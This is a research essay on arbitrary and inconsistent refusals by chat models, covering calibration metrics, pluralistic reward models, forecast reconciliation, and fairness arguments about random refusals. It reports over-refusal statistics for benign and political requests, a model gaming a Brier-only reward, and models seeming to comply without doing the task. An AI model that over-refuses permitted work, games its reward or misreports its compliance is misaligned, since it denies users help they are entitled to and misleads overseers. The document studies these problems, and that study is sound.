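### Training models to reproduce a split of opinion

Some researchers want a model's responses to vary when people's opinions do. One way to do this with a single model follows from the earlier calculation. The ideal model refuses 60% of the time if the reward model exactly captures a 60/40 split in favour of refusing, the reference odds are even, and β is 1.

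*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several reward models, with weights that add up to 1. For a prompt and two responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and let q be the total weight of the reward models that score it higher. The set of reward models is perfectly pairwise calibrated if q equals p for every prompt and pair of responses. Its error is the average of (q − p)². Unlike calibrating a model's confidence, this doesn't require a right answer, because it compares scores with opinions.

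For a 60/40 split, one reward model that prefers refusing has a q of 1 and an error of 0.16. Two reward models with opposite preferences and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed depends on how much error the developer accepts, not on the size of the population. A number proportional to 1/ε is enough to get the error below a small ε.

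They built such sets by training the first reward model on the shares of votes, training each later one on the remaining error, and readjusting the weights each time. On four datasets, two to four reward models together had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

Each reward model can then guide the training of a separate chat model. The developer can show users responses from all of these models, pick the one that suits a particular user, or choose one at random for each response according to the weights. If the developer chooses at random with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the chat models always act on their reward model's preference, 60% of users get a refusal and 40% get an answer. Two people who send the same request then get different decisions 48% of the time, compared with about 3% under ordinary RLHF at a β of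 0.1, which gives a 98% refusal rate.

Reproducing the population's views makes decisions less consistent between individuals. The 60/40 ratio has a stated reason, but nothing about a particular user or request explains why that user was among the 60%.

Matching the votes also doesn't determine how decisions on different requests are correlated. Suppose 60% of annotators would refuse request A and 60% would refuse request B. In one set of reward models, those with 60% of the weight score refusal higher on both requests, and the rest score answering higher on both. In another set, models with 20% of the weight score refusal higher on both requests, 40% only on A, and 40% only on B. Both sets match the votes exactly, but someone who sends both requests to the same randomly chosen chat model has a 40% chance of getting two answers with the first set and no chance with the second.

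The error is an average, so it allows large mistakes about particular requests. A set with an error of 0.01 could match opinion exactly on 96% of pairs and be wrong by 50 percentage points on the other 4%, for example by giving a 10/90 split where opinion is split 60/40.

Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than matching opinion. Many borderline requests concern such issues, so a developer who followed this advice would have to decide which requests are too sensitive to leave to a random draw.

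## Does a good calibration score fix the confidence given to a single question?

Calibration normally concerns questions that have a right answer, so it avoids the disputes over values that make borderline requests difficult. But a calibration score is an average, and even a perfect score doesn't determine how confident a model is on any single question. This matters when a developer has a model decline every question where its confidence is too low, because who gets an answer then depends on that confidence.

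### Four models with perfect calibration

Suppose four models give the same answers to 1,000 questions and get 70% of them right. The questions fall into four groups of 250, on which the models are right 100%, 80%, 80% and 20% of the time. The models differ only in the confidence they state. Model A always gives 70%. Model B gives one confidence for groups 1 and 2 and another for groups 3 and 4. Model C does the same but pairs group 1 with group 3 and group 2 with group 4. Model D distinguishes all four groups.

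| Model | Group 1 (100% right) | Group 2 (80% right) | Group 3 (80% right) | Group 4 (20% right) | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| D | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero for all four models. Model B, for example, is right on 450 of the 500 answers it gives at 90% confidence, and on 250 of the 500 it gives at 50%.

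The Brier score is the average of (q − z)², where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that no other confidence has a better expected score than the true probability. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions of widely varying difficulty and a forecaster that always gave 50%. The forecaster's ECE was zero, although it ignored both the question and the answer.

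AUROC, the third measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. Like the Brier score, AUROC distinguishes Model A from B and C but not B from C, whose confidence differs by 40 percentage points on half the questions.

If the developer's rule is to answer only when confidence is above 80%, Model A never answers. B and C each answer 500 questions and get 90% of them right, so these totals are also identical. But B answers group 2 and declines group 3, while C does the opposite. Answers to the two groups are equally reliable, so accuracy gives no reason to answer one and decline the other.

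Unlike maximising an average reward in the ideal case, minimising calibration error doesn't determine individual responses, because many different models can achieve the best possible score.

### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration within many groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. The developer chooses the groups, which may overlap. In every group, and for every confidence level v, the answers given with confidence v must have an accuracy within a small margin α of v.

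Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned about fairness. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community, but they would hurt the members who were well able to repay. Multicalibration protects those members if the collection of groups includes one that separates them from the rest of the community.

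In the worked example, the choice of collection determines which model passes. Suppose the collection pairs group 1 with group 2 and group 3 with group 4. Model B passes, but Model C fails because, within the first pair, it gives 90% confidence to questions it always gets right and 50% to questions it gets right 80% of the time. If the collection instead pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, C passes and B fails.

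Requiring calibration on all four pairs rules out both models. If confidence depends only on the group, D is the only model that passes. But D could have the same flaw at a finer level. Group 2 might consist of history questions that the model always gets right and chemistry questions that it gets right 60% of the time, and D would give them all 80% confidence.

The developer can't solve this by requiring calibration on every possible group, because some groups contain only one question, and calibration on those would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead propose using groups that are reasonably large and that a simple enough computation can identify from the available data. They proved that a multicalibrated predictor always exists for such a collection of groups and is only somewhat more complex than the rules defining them. Their algorithm can also make an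 existing predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy.

### How two models can be made to agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, let the models' own disagreements choose the groups. If one model gives 90% to a large set of questions and another gives 50%, they can't both match the accuracy on that set. Their procedure, Reconcile, uses this to correct the models:

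1. Find the questions on which the two confidences differ by more than ε.
2. Separate those where the first model is more confident from those where the second is.
3. On each set, compare each model's average confidence with the actual accuracy. Pick the model and set with the largest squared gap, weighted by the size of the set.
4. Shift that model's confidence on that set by the gap, and repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of questions.

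Models B and C disagree on groups 2 and 3. With ε at 5 percentage points, and leaving out a small rounding step, Reconcile makes four corrections:

| Correction | B's confidence in groups 1 to 4 | B's Brier score | C's confidence in groups 1 to 4 | C's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90, 90, 50, 50 | 0.1700 | 90, 50, 90, 50 | 0.1700 |
| Raise C on group 2 | 90, 90, 50, 50 | 0.1700 | 90, 80, 90, 50 | 0.1475 |
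| Raise B on group 3 | 90, 90, 80, 50 | 0.1475 | 90, 80, 90, 50 | 0.1475 |
| Lower B on group 2 | 90, 80, 80, 50 | 0.1450 | 90, 80, 90, 50 | 0.1475 |
| Lower C on group 3 | 90, 80, 80, 50 | 0.1450 | 90, 80, 80, 50 | 0.1450 |

The models now agree on everything and both have better Brier scores, but their calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.10. At the start, B's underconfidence on group 1 and overconfidence on group 2 cancelled out. Correcting group 2 left nothing to offset the error on group 1. A developer who chose models by calibration error alone would reject the improved versions.

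Roth and colleagues proved that every correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least αε²/16. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the starting scores. With α at 10%, the limit for this example is 21,760 corrections, but the process took only four. The amount of fresh data needed doesn't depend on how complex the models are.

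They conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can still be improved. This is their answer to predictive multiplicity, which they attribute to restricting the search to one type of model, such as linear classifiers. A reconciled model needn't belong to the original type. It is the old model plus a list of corrections. Applying those corrections to a new question requires running both original models to see whether they disagree.

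### What agreement leaves open

Reconcile never examined groups 1 and 4, because B and C already agreed there, so both models still give 50% to questions they get right only 20% of the time. Roth and colleagues say that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of past rain.

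The result also depends on which models take part. If Model A goes through the procedure with B, A's confidence on group 2 rises from 70% to 90%. If A goes through it with C instead, A's confidence falls to 50%. When B and C were reconciled, they settled on 80%. Each outcome improves the models involved or leaves them no worse, but the confidence given to a question from group 2 could fall on either side of the 80% rule.

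This stems from the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, and each can give a different probability. Roth and colleagues use the example of Alice, whose chance of dying within a year could be estimated from figures for people of her age, with her blood pressure or in her occupation. Using everything known about her would leave nobody to compare her with. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because we construct probabilities and an event needn't have a single true one. That may settle the philosophical question, but an insurer still has to choose a figure for Alice, and the choice affects what she pays.

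The guarantee is also weak for small classes. If two reconciled models differ by more than ε on under 1% of questions, their average confidence on a class that makes up 2% of questions could still differ by up to 50 percentage points plus ε. Roth and colleagues discuss this from the viewpoint of Kasey, one of the 1% on whom the models disagree. They can't tell Kasey which prediction is right, but they reply that so few people are affected that an institution can have experts review these cases or use whichever prediction is more favourable.

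Two models that nearly agree may still lead to different decisions. With ε at 10 percentage points, Reconcile would stop after two corrections. B would then give 90% to group 2 and 80% to group 3, and C would give 80% to group 2 and 90% to group 3. Under the rule to answer only above 80%, B would still answer group 2 but not group 3, and C would still answer group 3 but not group 2. Du, Ngo and Wu proved in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) that reconciled models can agree on every prediction and still lead to worse decisions than the originals. Their alternative also calibrates the models on the groups of cases that lead to each decision, but the developer has to specify the possible decisions and the loss from each in advance.

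All of these methods need outcomes to check against. If two models disagree about whether to comply with a borderline request, no later event shows that one of them was right, so Reconcile cannot correct either model.

### Calibration for each individual

In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) aimed for calibration on every case. They studied forecasts of quantities such as crime rates, where a calibrated forecaster's median should be too high half the time and too low half the time. They proved that nobody can verify calibration for each case from finite data if the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same case. Each case usually appears only once, and one outcome isn't enough to determine a distribution.

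A forecaster that uses random numbers can do better. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 20°C. A forecaster that always gives a median of 17°C is too low every time, but one that gives 17°C or 25°C with equal probability is too low half the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to do this for every percentile. They gave it a random number r between 0 and 1 with each case and rewarded it for placing the actual outcome at percentile r of its forecast.

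On data about crime in US communities, this improved calibration for the worst-served fifth of the test cases, without the researchers specifying any groups beforehand, but it also made the forecasts less precise. In a simulated lending market, the bank earned less from ordinary customers when it used the randomised forecaster, but more when customers exploited the forecaster's mistakes, because random errors are harder to exploit than systematic ones.

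This kind of individual calibration holds over repeated draws, but a person usually sees only one. Someone given the 25°C forecast has no better reason to believe it than the other possible forecast, 17°C. Averaging the two would remove the randomness, but the result, 21°C, would be too high every time. The method guarantees calibration for each case by making each forecast more arbitrary, and it doesn't cover answers that are either right or wrong.

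### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier penalty from this reward. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, and that expected reward is p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 60% chance has 0.36, so the reward also favours choosing the answer more likely to be right.

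The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the best strategy is to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this behaviour. A small Qwen model trained only on the Brier score reached a calibration error of 0.005 while getting almost no questions right.

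Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six unfamiliar datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar data, calibration error | Unfamiliar data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
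| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar questions, confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. A calibration score applies only to the mix of questions it was measured on. Model B in the worked example has no calibration error on the four groups combined, but its error would be 0.20 on a test of only groups 2 and 4.

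A model's calibration error can fall without its confidence getting better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence had shifted among a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy, much as in Model A. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

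Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the model behaved before training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in under 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning only rewards or penalises what the model produces, so it has few opportunities to reinforce low confidence.

They address this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. This improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

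### Does the confidence stay the same when someone asks again?

The Brier score discourages random variation in stated confidence, because any departure from the true probability adds to the expected penalty. *ConfTuner* (2025), which fine-tunes models with a similar score, proves that the ideal model always states the available value closest to its true chance of being right. Real models come fairly close to this consistency. When Damani and colleagues had their model reason repeatedly about its confidence in a fixed answer, the confidence it stated usually varied little.

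A model can be consistent in its confidence about one answer and still be inconsistent across different answers. When only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to at most 100%. But a model might answer "Paris" with 70% confidence on one attempt and "Lyon" with 60% on the next, for a total of 130%. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA, but above 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

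Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern across 11 models. They reworded the answering instructions in ten ways, and separately sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7. On the two datasets they report in most detail, stated confidence typically had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points or less when the answer kept its meaning. Confidence also barely changed when the answer's meaning changed. On one of those datasets, PopQA, the average calibration error was 0.61, so confidence was stable mostly because the models were confident about everything.

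Changing how one asks for the confidence has a larger effect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the probability that each was right. They then asked again in two equivalent ways, one of which requested the probability that the answer was wrong:

| Model | New wording | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed the 80% threshold |
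|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being wrong | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being wrong | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

If the models answered only when their confidence was above 80%, the wording of an internal prompt would therefore determine whether 4 to 9 of these 99 questions got an answer. Sampling may explain some of the changes for Claude Sonnet 5, which ran at its default temperature, but DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature 0.

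*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence models stated under two prompt formats. This can be consistent with the small variation Xia and colleagues measured. If a model states between 90% and 95% confidence in nearly every answer, a new format can almost completely change how the questions rank by confidence while changing each figure by only a few points.

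A model may not have a single underlying confidence to report. It can state its confidence, and software can also read confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its answer tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two measures on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. If a developer has a model decline questions when its confidence is below a threshold, switching measures without moving the threshold would change which questions it declines.

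There is less evidence about repeated training, and no published study appears to compare stated confidence on individual questions across training runs. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a calibration method with three seeds on each of four models. The overall calibration error barely changed between seeds for two of the models (standard deviation at most 0.002) and varied more for the other two. But runs with the same calibration error can differ in their confidence on individual questions, as Models B and C do.

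Two other studies suggest that individual outcomes vary. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard classification tasks and found that individual predictions could change considerably between seeds even when accuracy was similar. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning to decline questions they were likely to get wrong. On trivia questions, one training variant did better than another with two seeds and worse with the third. A separate program that selected which answers to give produced nearly the same gain with all three seeds.

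## Is it wrong for borderline decisions to be arbitrary?

If a model refuses a request by chance, the user can complain that someone else got an answer to the same question. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that such complaints are weaker than they seem. They discuss employers and lenders, who are largely free to choose their own criteria.

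Suppose a bank turns down someone who would have repaid the loan. Every method of choosing borrowers makes some mistakes, so one mistake doesn't make the method arbitrary. The applicant would have to show that another method would have served the bank better. But that would only show that the bank is bad at making money, and it has no duty to applicants to be good at that. Creel and Hellman give the same answer to the demand that like cases be treated alike. Applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, so a method that wrongly separates them just serves its purpose badly.

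They allow exceptions. A bank that rejects people because of their race wrongs them, whether or not the policy is profitable. An employer that advertises its criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the advertisement.

They also think that scale matters. Applicants marked down by one employer's software for using a certain font can look for work elsewhere, but they may not find any if most employers use the same software. On this view, the main wrong is shutting people out of much of an important area of life. That needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks and a rational rule has, though it may not be good enough.

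### Does this apply to a chat model?

Unlike most lenders, chat model developers publish detailed rules about what their models should do. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions. A user who pays for a service because of such rules and then gets a baseless refusal has much the same complaint as the misled job applicant. But Anthropic has announced that its classifiers will block some harmless requests, so its users can't claim that it promised otherwise.

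A popular chat model makes decisions for far more people than any employer does. But it usually refuses a request rather than a person, so someone who can't get an answer about locks can still get help with a tax return. Refusals mainly exclude people who keep making the same kind of request. On RefusalBench, the four Anthropic models refused 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme, so an enzyme designer who relied on them would be in a similar position to the applicant with the wrong font. The designer could switch to another model, since Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of all the benign prompts. Switching might not help if developers came to rely on the same safety data or filter.

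Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several equally good models and pick one at random for each decision, so that the same people don't lose every time. This suggests that a stable arbitrary refusal is worse than a random one. Suppose 1,000 people send equally harmless requests and a model refuses 30% of them:

| Type of refusal | No answer after one attempt | After two attempts | After three attempts |
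|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 300 people | 300 people | 300 people |
| Random | 300 people | 90 people | 27 people |

The random model is better for people who try again, whether their requests are harmless or harmful. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Random refusals mostly stop people who accept the first refusal, and there is little reason to think those are the dangerous ones. A stable refusal is also easier for a developer to reproduce and correct once somebody reports it.

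### When is a lottery fair?

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that some decisions should be random. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason for them to have it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance.

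Broome extends this to unequal claims. A stronger claim should bring a better chance, but a slightly weaker one should still bring some chance. In a simple weighted lottery, people with claims of strength 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that deciding by lottery can be very unfair when claims are far apart. It would be hard to defend a lottery that gave a medicine to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with enough places on a support programme for a quarter of the people. Half the places went to those with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and a lottery decided the rest. The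 share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year fell by only 0.8%.

Lotteries can also prevent repeated exclusion. If three employers rank the same applicants in the same order and each interviews the top quarter, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead chooses a quarter at random, only 42% get none.

This argument depends on scarcity, and a chat model's answers usually aren't scarce. If two people have equally good claims to an answer, the model can answer both. Answers become scarce only if the developer limits total harm, as under an expected safety constraint, because each risky answer then uses up part of the allowance. If the limit allowed answers to only half of a set of interchangeable requests, choosing among them by lottery would be fairer than choosing by word count. But this holds only if the losers can't draw again, and chat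 users can usually resend the request.

Ordinary sampling also differs from the kind of lottery Jain and colleagues defend. They reject human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomisation, because it need not follow the strength of people's claims, and social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. Similarly, a model's refusal probabilities can depend on a keyword or on which pretraining run the developer used. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, where a court must assess each defendant separately instead of comparing them. Most requests to a chat model are more like criminal cases, since whether it is safe to answer one person rarely depends on who else is asking.

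### The case against unwanted variation

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein take a much less favourable view of random variation in their book *Noise*. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical, and warn that it can create "rampant injustice" (quoted by Econlib). In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak cites one of the book's examples, in which executives expected their insurance underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual difference was about 55%.

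Part of their argument is mathematical. Bias is the average error, noise is the spread of errors around that average, and

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If the right premium is $5,000 and two underwriters quote $2,000 and $8,000, their average is right and the bias is zero, but each customer gets a quote that is wrong by $3,000. A target for the overall refusal rate has a similar weakness, because a model can meet it while needlessly refusing one request and giving a harmful answer to another.

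Removing noise doesn't always reduce error, however. Suppose a model should answer a request but refuses it 60% of the time. If the developer makes it always give its most likely response, it will refuse every time. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, noise² falls from 0.24 to 0, but bias² rises from 0.36 to 1, so the total error rises from 0.60 to 1.

People disagree about which response to a borderline request would be an error, so the main objection to noise, meaning arbitrary variation between decisions, is unequal treatment. Kahneman applies the term only to organisations that want to speak "with one voice", and he welcomes variety among film reviewers. Variety is similarly welcome when a model writes a different poem each time. Deciding whether a company's policy permits a request is more like insurance underwriting, where customers can reasonably expect the same decision whoever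 handles their case.

A fixed formula eliminates noise and to that extent prevents unequal treatment, but a chat model that samples its responses does not. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, makes the claim about algorithms in general. Kahneman points out that nobody can detect noise in a single judgement. He recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same case to many employees and compares their answers, without needing to know the right one. Larsen in effect ran a noise audit of four models by sampling their responses repeatedly.

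### Do arbitrary refusals violate human rights?

Gomez and colleagues found that changing the random seed could reverse roughly 30% of toxicity decisions, and they argue that such decisions violate human rights. They compare this to a judge who decides by flipping a coin, which they say is a violation even when the result is legally correct, because the fault is in the procedure. Their main legal source is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties.

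Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". Governments may restrict it only by law and only where necessary for certain aims, such as protecting public order or other people's reputations. A restriction decided by a random seed meets neither condition. But deleting a post stops someone from imparting information, whereas a model's refusal leaves users free to write and publish the same thing themselves. A refusal does affect their freedom to seek and receive information, but often only slightly, because they can find it elsewhere. It is also harder to argue that a company restricts expression by declining to write a poem than by deleting one a user wrote.

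The argument is more convincing when refusals follow a pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) measured how often models refused to write flyers and poems criticising governments. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that major models were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. It warned that applications built on these models could spread such restrictions worldwide. Purely random refusals would threaten political speech less, because they wouldn't single out critics of any particular government.

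Article 19 requires law to define the restrictions, so another possible test is whether a developer's rules are clear. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that broad, vague rules at six AI companies often led to undue limits on speech and access to information. In 2024, the organisation's researchers found that chatbots refused over 40% of 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics. The figure fell to about 25% when they repeated the test, as they report in an article for FIRE, an American free-speech group.

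Gomez and colleagues argue that a classifier is discriminatory if random seeds affect its decisions about one group more than another, even if there is a clear explanation. That seems too strong, since posts about some groups may be harder to classify. The objection is more straightforward when a model treats equivalent requests differently according to group or language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. About 61.5% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language, so the refusals weren't an unavoidable result of caution.

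*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates also depended on religion, with the highest rates for Jews and Muslims and the lowest for Taoists. Whether a higher rate harms a group depends on the request, since refusing to insult Muslims protects them but refusing neutral questions about Islam denies people information. Creel and Hellman would also object to refusals based on race or religion, but their objection would be that the reason is bad, not that the decision is arbitrary.

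The procedural argument relies partly on article 14, which guarantees a fair hearing before a court. A chat refusal isn't a trial, but the principle that people should get reasons and a way to challenge a decision still makes sense. Chat models often fall short of this standard. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar content. GPT-4.1 gave content length as the reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Newer models sometimes appeared to comply without doing what the user asked. Buyl and colleagues add that legal precedents develop slowly enough for courts to correct them, while a model can repeat an annotator's choice across millions of conversations with no built-in review.

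Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that human-rights treaties mainly bind states, but argue that they also bind companies indirectly, through laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and through international frameworks for business. When a model refuses to answer, these treaties are more useful as a standard for criticising its developer than as proof that the developer has broken the law.

### Do arbitrary differences always affect the outcome?

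An arbitrary difference between models may do little harm if a person makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained one model on one year of past admissions and another on two. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

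Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would have improved their chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore can't exclude an effect that applicants would care about.

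Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers largely ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. When a chat model refuses a request, usually no person reviews the refusal before the user sees it. The experiment therefore gives some support to having people review disputed refusals, but it doesn't show that arbitrary refusals are harmless without such review.

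### How much should developers worry?

Many refusals do the user little harm. Someone who can't get a limerick about a politician has lost a minute, and on Creel and Hellman's account, exclusion matters less when the thing denied is unimportant. But the same request can matter far more to one person than another. A question about a drug overdose might come from a novelist or from a frightened parent, and a model that refuses at random is as likely to refuse the parent as the novelist.

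Users can often rephrase a refused request or try another model, which helps most when the refusal depended on chance or on a keyword. People who assume the first refusal is final benefit less from these options. Other sources of help may also get worse over time. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests for help in evading unjust or absurd rules, warns that if people move from public forums to private chats, the forums' archive of practical advice will stop growing.

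Another defence is that any line has to fall somewhere. This defends a clear rule with a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h treats drivers at 50 and 51 differently, although they are about equally safe, and few people find this unfair because the limit is public and applies to everyone. The same argument doesn't defend a model that refuses 90 of 300 interchangeable questions about locks, because no line separates the 90 from the rest.

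Developers can also reply that they are responsible for overall risk, and that any workable safeguard will block some harmless requests. Gomez and colleagues answer that a wrongful restriction is no less severe when the same model has corrected an error elsewhere. That is true for the person affected, but every imperfect safeguard wrongs somebody by this standard, so the standard can't help a developer choose between safeguards.

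It is better to judge inconsistent refusals by whether the inconsistency makes anyone safer. It does little when a single answer is enough to cause harm. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer, while a legitimate user who asks once has a 50% chance of leaving without one. Random refusals can reduce harm that grows with every response, such as spam, because the spammer needs about twice as many attempts. They can also help if the developer detects repeated attempts and suspends the account.

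## What makes individual responses more consistent, and at what cost?

Inconsistent refusals often do little to improve safety, so developers have good reason to reduce them. The right method depends on the source of the inconsistency. Combining several trained models reduces the effect of chance during training, while changing how a model samples its responses can make repeated answers agree. Neither method determines how the model should respond to an unclear request.

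### Averaging several models

Long and colleagues, who found that some fairness methods made predictions about students less stable, also tested a remedy. They trained several classifiers with different seeds and averaged their scores, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose two developers each average m models from the same training process. For any one person, the probability that the two averages differ by at least ν is no more than

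4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

This limit falls exponentially as m grows, but it is very conservative. Under it, each developer would need 877 models to guarantee with 95% probability that the two averages differ by at most 0.1.

Far fewer models were enough in practice. On the Brazilian exam data, Long and colleagues measured how much ten such averages varied. Once each average contained 30 models, even the least stable students' scores varied no more than they had before the fairness method. On another set of student data, 17 models were enough. The averages also kept the gap between groups small, although no proof guarantees this.

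A stable score doesn't ensure a stable decision. If a person's average score over all possible training runs is exactly at the threshold, two developers who each average the scores from several models can easily get results on opposite sides of it, however many models they use. Long and colleagues' guarantee for decisions therefore requires that few scores lie near 0.5.

Training so many models also takes a lot of compute. Based on the figures Chang and colleagues reported for a model with only 1 billion parameters, training 30 complete models would take about 23,000 GPU-hours. Post-training one pretrained model 30 times would take only about 1,650 GPU-hours, but it would not remove the pretraining run's larger influence on which prompts the model refuses. Reconciling forecasts takes only two models, but it requires outcomes to check the forecasts against, and refusals have no such outcomes.

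### Declining to decide when models disagree

Cooper and colleagues use the majority prediction of a set of models only if self-consistency reaches a minimum level, and otherwise make no prediction. With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, the system makes a prediction only if at most 14 models differ from the majority. Under this rule, random forests would make no prediction for almost half of the people in the COMPAS data.

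On Old Adult, the income dataset, single random forests had an error rate of 17%. The combined system's error rate was 8% for the people it classified and close to 40% for those it declined to classify. These figures imply that it declined roughly a quarter of cases. It declined men more often than women. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was itself an ensemble, which reduced disagreement before the final vote. This version declined fewer people and treated the sexes more equally, but its error rate rose to 14%.

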